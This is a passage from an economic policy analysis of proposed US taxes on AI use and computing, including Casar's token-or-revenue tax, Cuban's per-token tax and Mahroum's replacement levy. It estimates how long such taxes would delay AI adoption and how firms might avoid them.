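Congress could raise the after-tax cost of servers in every state at once by ending the full write-off for them, but companies could still build abroad. The Tax Foundation raises this objection to two recent Senate proposals on data centers, because neither covers facilities in other countries. Moving abroad costs more than moving between states, since companies would have to deal with foreign power grids, export controls on chips and laws on where they may store data. A small federal tax increase would therefore probably drive away fewer data centers than the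 loss of one state's exemption, and more of its effect would come from companies building less overall.

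## Proposed taxes on AI use and whether they would slow it

Taxes on data centers raise the cost of building AI, but companies can avoid many of them by building elsewhere. In 2025 and 2026, politicians, economists and several heads of technology companies proposed taxing the sale or use of AI instead. Some want to raise money for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and others also want to slow those job losses.

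### The main proposals

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026), of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, groups the options by who would pay. Data center operators would pay taxes on electricity, water or equipment, and employers on robots or layoffs. AI companies and their business customers would pay taxes on AI revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Ramzanali doesn't favor any one option, but argues that AI now adds little to public revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor.

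In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with two colleagues. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would owe either 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he wants the tax "both to slow down job loss" and to fund these jobs.

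Casar told the New York Times that charging companies the higher of the token tax and the revenue tax stops them from escaping the tax by redefining a token (reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*). The token tax is higher only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times what it charges for them. The revenue tax would therefore apply to most paid services, and the token tax to AI that a company gives away, such as a free chatbot.

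The table lists the proposals with definite rates.

| What the tax would apply to | Backer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' tokens or revenue | Rep. Greg Casar | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment |
| Revenue from the use of AI models | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 3% |
| Customers' token charges | Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo | 10% |
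| Number of tokens | Mark Cuban, investor | under 50 cents per million |
| Hours that AI systems run | Sami Mahroum, formerly of the OECD | 5% or 15% of the matching wages |
| Data centers' electricity | Rep. Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Ownership of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Sen. Bernie Sanders | 50%, once, with shares going to the public |

Other backers have not named a rate. Bill Gates wants taxes on tokens and robots, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly by the energy they use. Senator Ron Wyden proposes taxing data centers' gross receipts and ending full expensing for them, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Republicans are divided. Senator Mike Rounds told CPA Practice Advisor (*Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*) that a tax would send AI development elsewhere, while Senator Josh Hawley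 called the push for a tax "not bad".

These taxes would affect the price of AI differently, even though their rates look similar. If AI companies passed on a 3 percent revenue tax in full, the after-tax price of rented AI would rise 3 percent, about as much as robot prices rose for large firms when South Korea cut its automation tax credit in 2018. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of Goldman Sachs's forecast for American AI spending in 2026, so it would barely change the price of AI. The Sanders tax would change who owns the AI companies without changing the price of using AI.

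Cuban's tax, described in CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*, is a fixed amount per token, so it would raise prices by the largest percentage for the cheapest models, which do most of the simple work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, lists prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. At those prices, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add about 1 percent to the price of GPT-5 Pro, 26 percent to that of Claude Sonnet 4 and 340 percent to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

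### The case against taxing AI use

In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), the think tank ITIF argues that a tax on computing power would slow the spread of a technology that raises productivity, especially among small firms, and would push investment to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. It also argues that the tax would do little to protect tax revenue and that the mass unemployment it is meant to address is unlikely.

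ITIF calculates that labor's share of national income would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue fell. But this calculation only considers whether revenue is lower in dollars than the year before. Growth and inflation normally raise revenue by several percent a year, so if labor's share shrank by a point every year, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy without ever falling in dollars.

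The effect of an AI tax on small firms is also easy to overstate. Small firms short of cash respond strongly to the price of machines because they must pay for a machine before it earns anything, whereas they pay for rented AI as they use it. A 3 percent tax would add $30 to a monthly bill of $1,000.

Castro and Kim (2026), in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, apply ITIF's case against AI taxes to South Korea, where productivity in services and at smaller firms has lagged. They accept that governments may need new sources of revenue, but propose broadening existing taxes on consumption and corporate profits so that using AI costs no more than it does now.

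Economists have a more general objection to taxing what businesses buy from each other. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, appeals to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that a government should let firms produce as efficiently as they can and tax the final output. Drug companies, weather services and accountants all use AI, so a tax on computing would raise their costs and then the prices of their products. Albrecht prefers a broad consumption tax, which doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI did the work.

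Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also treat consumption taxes as the main source of revenue if AI shrinks labor's share of income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, follow them in proposing a token tax that exempts sales to businesses. This exemption avoids the problem that Albrecht describes but also removes any effect on jobs. A company that replaced its support staff with a chatbot would pay no token tax, because it would be buying the AI as a business. A government must therefore choose between leaving firms' production decisions undistorted and discouraging automation.

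Some economists want to discourage automation, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing a "sensible policy lever" for doing so. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a reason based on consumer demand. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers, and one of them replaces staff who had spent $60 of their wages on the ten firms' products. That firm loses only about $6 of sales, and its rivals lose the other $54. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the group, and more competition makes the problem worse. In the model, a tax on automation solves the problem, but retraining, a universal basic income and a tax on capital income do not. The result applies only if AI displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs.

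### The claim that adoption will happen anyway

The strongest version of the opposite view comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that economic incentives and physical limits largely determine which technologies people develop, so barriers can delay full automation but not prevent it. Their evidence includes inventions that several people made independently, such as the telephone and the jet engine, and failed attempts at control, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s.

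They accept that some countries held back nuclear power, but argue that this was easy because coal and gas could take its place. They think human cloning does not test the theory because it offers no advantage quickly enough. Luke Drago, cofounder of Workshop Labs, rejects this determinism in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can influence which technologies come first.

Barnett and colleagues' argument implies that a tax would only postpone automation, though they do not discuss taxes. In *How to tax AI*, Mahroum (2026) defends a 15 percent levy partly by arguing that AI would still be far cheaper than people. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that a tax can slow AI or raise a lot of money, but not both, because a tax that sharply reduced AI use would leave little to tax.

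Suppose a worker costs $100 to do a task and AI costs $10. A 10 percent tax raises the cost of AI to $11, and a 100 percent tax raises it to $20, a fifth of the wage. The tax would have to reach 900 percent to make the firm indifferent. More generally, if AI costs a share a of the wage, the tax that removes its advantage is

break-even tax = 1/a − 1

If AI costs half as much as the worker, a tax on AI must reach 100 percent to make the two cost the same. If AI costs 95 percent as much, a tax of about 5 percent is enough. A 10 percent tax changes a firm's decision only if AI costs between 91 and 100 percent as much as the worker.

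The same example shows why a token tax would be a poor replacement for taxes on wages. Weinberg chose 10 percent because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes, according to The AI Daily Brief. But American payroll taxes raise $15.30 on $100 of wages, while a 10 percent tax on the $10 AI bill raises $1. The token tax would have to be 153 percent to raise the same amount.

### How long a tax delays adoption

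A task for which AI is barely cheaper than a worker today will probably be much cheaper to automate next year. The effect of a tax is therefore easiest to measure in time. Let A be the cost of AI for a task today, W the cost of a worker, t the tax rate and g the yearly logarithmic rate at which AI gets cheaper. After s years, AI costs A × e^(−gs). Without a tax, the firm switches to AI when this equals W. With the tax, it waits until (1 + t) × A × e^(−gs) equals W. Subtracting one date from the other gives

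delay = ln(1 + t) / g

The tax delays the automation of every task by the same amount of time, regardless of the wage or the starting cost. If the price of AI halves every year, its continuous rate of decline, g, is 0.69, and a 10 percent tax delays automation by about seven weeks.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, which is roughly 66 percent a year. For comparison, the next table includes a slower rate that may better suit machines such as industrial robots.

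| Tax rate | Price falls 10% a year | Price halves every year | Price falls 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 weeks | 10 days | 6 days |
| 3% | 15 weeks | 2 weeks | 9 days |
| 10% | 11 months | 7 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 15% | 16 months | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 100% | 6.6 years | 1 year | 7 months |

The tax rates that Casar and Amodei propose would delay adoption by about two weeks or less if AI keeps getting cheaper as fast as it has. The delay would stay the same length for as long as the tax lasts. If the price halves every year, holding the after-tax price at today's level would require a 100 percent tax after one year, 300 percent after two and 700 percent after three.

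The automation tax that Acemoglu and colleagues propose would apply only to machines that barely save firms money. If the price of AI halves every year, however, few tasks will stay barely profitable to automate for long. A task that AI does for 5 percent less than a worker would cost over 50 percent less than the worker a year later.

A fixed tax per token, like Cuban's, becomes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper. If it starts at 25 percent of a model's price and the price halves every year, it reaches 100 percent after two years. The tax also keeps the cost of a million tokens from ever falling below 50 cents, which could permanently prevent large amounts of AI use worth less than that. Replacing a salaried worker, however, is rarely worth so little per token.

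Besides tokens, firms that automate also pay to connect the AI to their own systems, check its work and correct its mistakes. If these other costs stay constant, the delay formula still holds, because the firm waits for the AI bill to fall to the wage minus those costs. If the other costs alone exceed the wage, the firm would not switch even if tokens were free.

Suppose a worker costs $100, the AI bill is $5, and the other costs of using AI are $100 but falling by $10 a year. Without a tax, the firm switches to AI after six months, when the other costs reach $95. A 10 percent tax on the AI bill adds 50 cents, which delays the switch by less than three weeks. For tasks that AI can't yet do reliably, adoption depends on better models and on firms reorganizing their work, and a tax on tokens doesn't directly affect either.

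### How AI use responds to price

The available estimates come mostly from marketplaces where developers pay by the token. *State of AI* compares models on OpenRouter and finds that a model 10 percent cheaper than another is used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more, an elasticity of about 0.06. This correlation must understate how much use responds to price, because better models cost more and also attract more users. The study notes that some very cheap models are hardly used, and that developers prefer an expensive model when a good answer saves them an hour.

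*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to estimate short-run price elasticities of demand for AI. They are just above 1, lower than Zwick and Mahon's estimate of 4.4 for equipment purchases by the largest American firms. The next table shows how much a tax would reduce AI use at three elasticities if prices rose by the full amount of the tax.

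| Tax | Elasticity of 0.06 | Elasticity of 1.1 | Elasticity of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2% | 3% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 10% | 34% |
| 100% | 4% | 53% | 95% |

The middle column is the best guide, though it could overstate or understate the response to a tax. Part of the response in a marketplace may come from developers switching from one model to another, which a tax on every model would not cause. But a short-run estimate leaves out firms that have not yet started to use AI, which may respond more strongly once they have had time to plan.

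AI use does depend on price, and ITIF is right that a tax would reduce it, but that doesn't mean the delay would be long. Suppose AI use grows only because AI gets cheaper. With an elasticity of e, use grows at a rate of e × g a year, and the tax lowers the log of use by e × ln(1 + t). Dividing this loss by the growth rate gives a delay of ln(1 + t)/g again. A higher elasticity increases the loss and the growth rate in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the delay.

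AI use also grows for other reasons, such as better models, so the lost use returns sooner. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, doubling about every ten weeks. At that pace, growth would make up the 10 percent loss from a 10 percent tax in about 11 days, and the 53 percent loss from a 100 percent tax in about 11 weeks. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, but its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing.

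Buyers seem to care more about quality than price. Nagle and Yue (2025) find that closed models, which only their developers can license, account for 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter and cost on average six times as much as open models, which anyone can download and run. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks, nearly all of it because of newer models and almost none because of rivals' lower prices. If firms will not accept a somewhat weaker model to save most of their bill, a tax of a few percent will seldom persuade them to do without AI.

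A shortage of computing power would weaken the effect further. If AI companies sell all they can produce, a tax lowers what they earn on each token instead of raising what customers pay. The previous section's supply and demand formula also applies to taxes. With a demand elasticity of 1.1 and a supply elasticity of 1, a 10 percent tax reduces use by about 5 percent, half as much as in the table.

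### Agents that use more tokens per task

The delay formula uses the price of AI for a given task, which may be falling more slowly than the price of a token. AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, read and write far more text than chatbots. *State of AI* also finds that where tokens became much cheaper, people gave the models longer texts and ran them more times. If the price of a token halved but an agent used three times as many tokens for a task, the task would cost 50 percent more.

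In practice the bill would rise by somewhat less, because agents often reread the same files, and AI companies charge less for text that a model has already processed. Longer requests may also do more. If an agent uses three times as many tokens but finishes a job that used to need a programmer's help, it may have become cheaper relative to the programmer. The right measure is the cost of a finished task, which can't be determined from token counts alone.

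Taxes would matter more for the most difficult work if that cost is falling slowly there. At a decline of 10 percent a year, a 10 percent tax causes a delay of 11 months, as the table shows. A tax would then delay the most ambitious uses of AI the longest and would hardly affect routine office tasks that a cheap model can already do for a fraction of the wage.

Firms can also offset a tax by using cheaper models. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes businesses responding to rising token bills by moving simple tasks to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues report that open models cost 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. At that discount, a firm could cancel out a 10 percent tax by moving about a tenth of its AI work from closed to open models. The AI companies would lose revenue, but the tax would not save any jobs.

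### Taxing the computing that trains AI

A tax on computing power would apply earlier, when companies train their models. Its supporters include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Gordon and Patel point out that the tax base would shrink as training became more efficient. Irwin and colleagues describe a similar problem when models are used. If a developer halves the calculations a model needs to write 1,000 tokens, a tax on calculations also falls by half, even though the model replaces as much human work as before. They therefore prefer a tax on tokens, though they would accept a mix of the two.

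A tax on training runs would also give developers a stronger reason to find algorithms that reach the same result with less computing. If the tax covered their experiments as well, it could slow that search.

The delay formula applies to training too. A 100 percent tax would set a developer back one year if better algorithms each year halved the computing needed for a given result, and about three years if they cut it by only 20 percent a year.

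A legislature would also have to define taxable computing. Albrecht asks whether the definition should include a chip that draws video game graphics or a phone that corrects spelling. A narrow definition would encourage companies to relabel their work to avoid the tax, and a broad one would tax almost everything with a processor.

### Avoiding the tax

Tokens are also hard to define, as Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the policy institute American Action Forum, notes in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). According to Irwin and colleagues, different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also depends on the language. An AI company knows exactly how many tokens its model used, but outsiders see only the answer. The company could underreport the count, leave out the hidden tokens the model uses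 while reasoning, or substitute a cheaper model for the one it reports.

Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies, which run the models, check token counts in three stages. They would first estimate the number from the outside. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open its systems to auditors. The paper concedes that the technical problems of the first two stages remain unsolved, so a token tax today would depend on audits.

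A tax on the value of sales is much easier to check, because companies already record what they charge. Casar's bill mostly works this way, since the revenue tax would normally be the higher one. The main difficulty with taxing sales is AI built into a product with other features. If an office software package includes an AI assistant at no extra charge, someone has to decide how much of the price is for AI.

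Firms could avoid either tax by downloading an open model and running it on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and suggest an international register of advanced chips. Mahroum proposes that firms register powerful hardware and estimate their use from its capacity and electricity consumption. Under Casar's bill, a firm that runs an open model pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. To collect it, the tax authority would have to find the model and prove why the firm installed it.

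At low tax rates, few firms would probably switch to open models to avoid the tax. Firms could already save around 90 percent by switching, yet most of their use stays with closed models. Saving a few percent more would tempt only firms that were nearly ready to switch. A 100 percent tax would tempt many more, and could push business toward open models, many of them Chinese, without slowing automation.

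Whether an AI tax leads companies to move abroad depends on where the government charges it. A tax on servers gives companies a reason to build in other countries, but a token tax charged where the customer is does not, because an American user would pay it whether the model ran in Texas or Brazil. ITIF's warning about lost investment therefore applies much more to taxes on computing than to taxes on use. Irwin and colleagues think that charging the tax where customers are would also help poorer countries, which use AI but have few AI companies to tax.

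Firms that use AI could also avoid a tax by sending work abroad. An American bank facing a high tax on AI could hire a firm in another country to process its loan applications with untaxed AI. Mahroum suggests charging imports according to the AI used to produce them, modeled on existing carbon charges. That would require foreign companies to report their AI use truthfully. At a rate of 3 percent, few firms would send work abroad to avoid the tax, because moving it would cost more than the tax.

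Smaller countries also face a political obstacle. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs, and Irwin and colleagues expect the same reaction to token taxes. They suggest that groups of countries, such as the European Union, act together.

### Taxing AI that replaces workers, but not AI that assists them

A tax only on AI that replaces workers would avoid most of the objections, if a tax authority could identify replacement. Mahroum tries to do this with a plan to tax each hour that an AI system works at a share of the hourly wage for the same job. The rate would be 5 percent when people remain in charge of decisions and 15 percent when the AI does the whole job. Auditors would apply the higher rate if people meaningfully handled fewer than 40 percent of the cases.

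Mahroum gives the example of a law firm that replaces 25 paralegals, each paid $65,000, with 50,000 hours of AI work. A 15 percent levy on the $1,625,000 in wages costs the firm $243,750. If the AI costs a tenth of the wages, the levy is 150 percent of the AI bill, a far higher rate than any token tax proposed in Congress. Yet the firm still pays $406,250 in total, a quarter of the wages.

The lower rate of 5 percent would not persuade the firm to keep many people. If ten paralegals handled 40 percent of the contracts and AI handled the rest, the firm would spend $650,000 on wages, $97,500 on AI and $48,750 on the levy. The total of $796,250 is almost twice the cost of full automation. The levy on full automation would have to be 39 percent, rather than 15, to make the two options cost the same.

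The firm could qualify for the 5 percent rate more cheaply if one paralegal could skim 40 percent of the AI's contracts in a tenth of the usual time. It would keep one job out of 25, and its total cost would be about $309,000, less than with no paralegals at all. Auditors would then have to judge whether skimming counts as meaningful handling. The tax would also shrink as AI got faster. If the AI read the contracts in 5,000 hours instead of 50,000, the full levy would be $24,375, only 1.5 percent of the paralegals' wages.

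The distinction between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them may not last either. Barnett and colleagues call it a false choice because they expect fully automatic systems to be more useful eventually. In their example, a cleaner with a vacuum is still limited by working hours, while a company can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms on their own. Even now, the same model can help a programmer in one firm and take over the job in another. Similarly, the type of machine that firms in Finland bought did not predict whether they would hire or cut staff.

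Choi and Connell, in a paper summarized by TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026), propose a national sales tax on AI use whose rate would rise when real wages fell and become a subsidy when they rose. An independent body would set the rate, and the government would track workers' pay rather than individual firms. In their model, AI may mostly replace workers or mostly make them more productive, and a fixed tax designed for one case does serious harm in the other. The variable tax was the only policy they compared that raised welfare in both cases. They would combine it with equal tax treatment of labor and capital.

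Casar's bill adjusts its tax rate in a similar way but uses a broad unemployment rate that also counts people who have given up looking for work, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The tax rate rises once this measure passes 5 percent, whatever the cause, so it would rise in a recession like that of 2009 even if AI had displaced no workers. Choi and Connell's version would need an estimate of how much unemployment AI had caused, which is much harder to measure.

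An adjustable tax rate also cannot delay adoption much. If AI prices halved every year, raising the tax from 3 to 20 percent when wages fell would delay adoption by about another 11 weeks. The extra revenue would still arrive when workers needed it, and could pay for retraining or new jobs.

Congress is also considering a subsidy for firms that keep their workers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler propose a tax credit worth 30 percent of what a firm spends teaching its staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The tax authority would only need receipts for the courses and would not have to decide whether the AI replaced anyone. But a firm that trained its staff and then found it needed fewer of them could still claim the credit.
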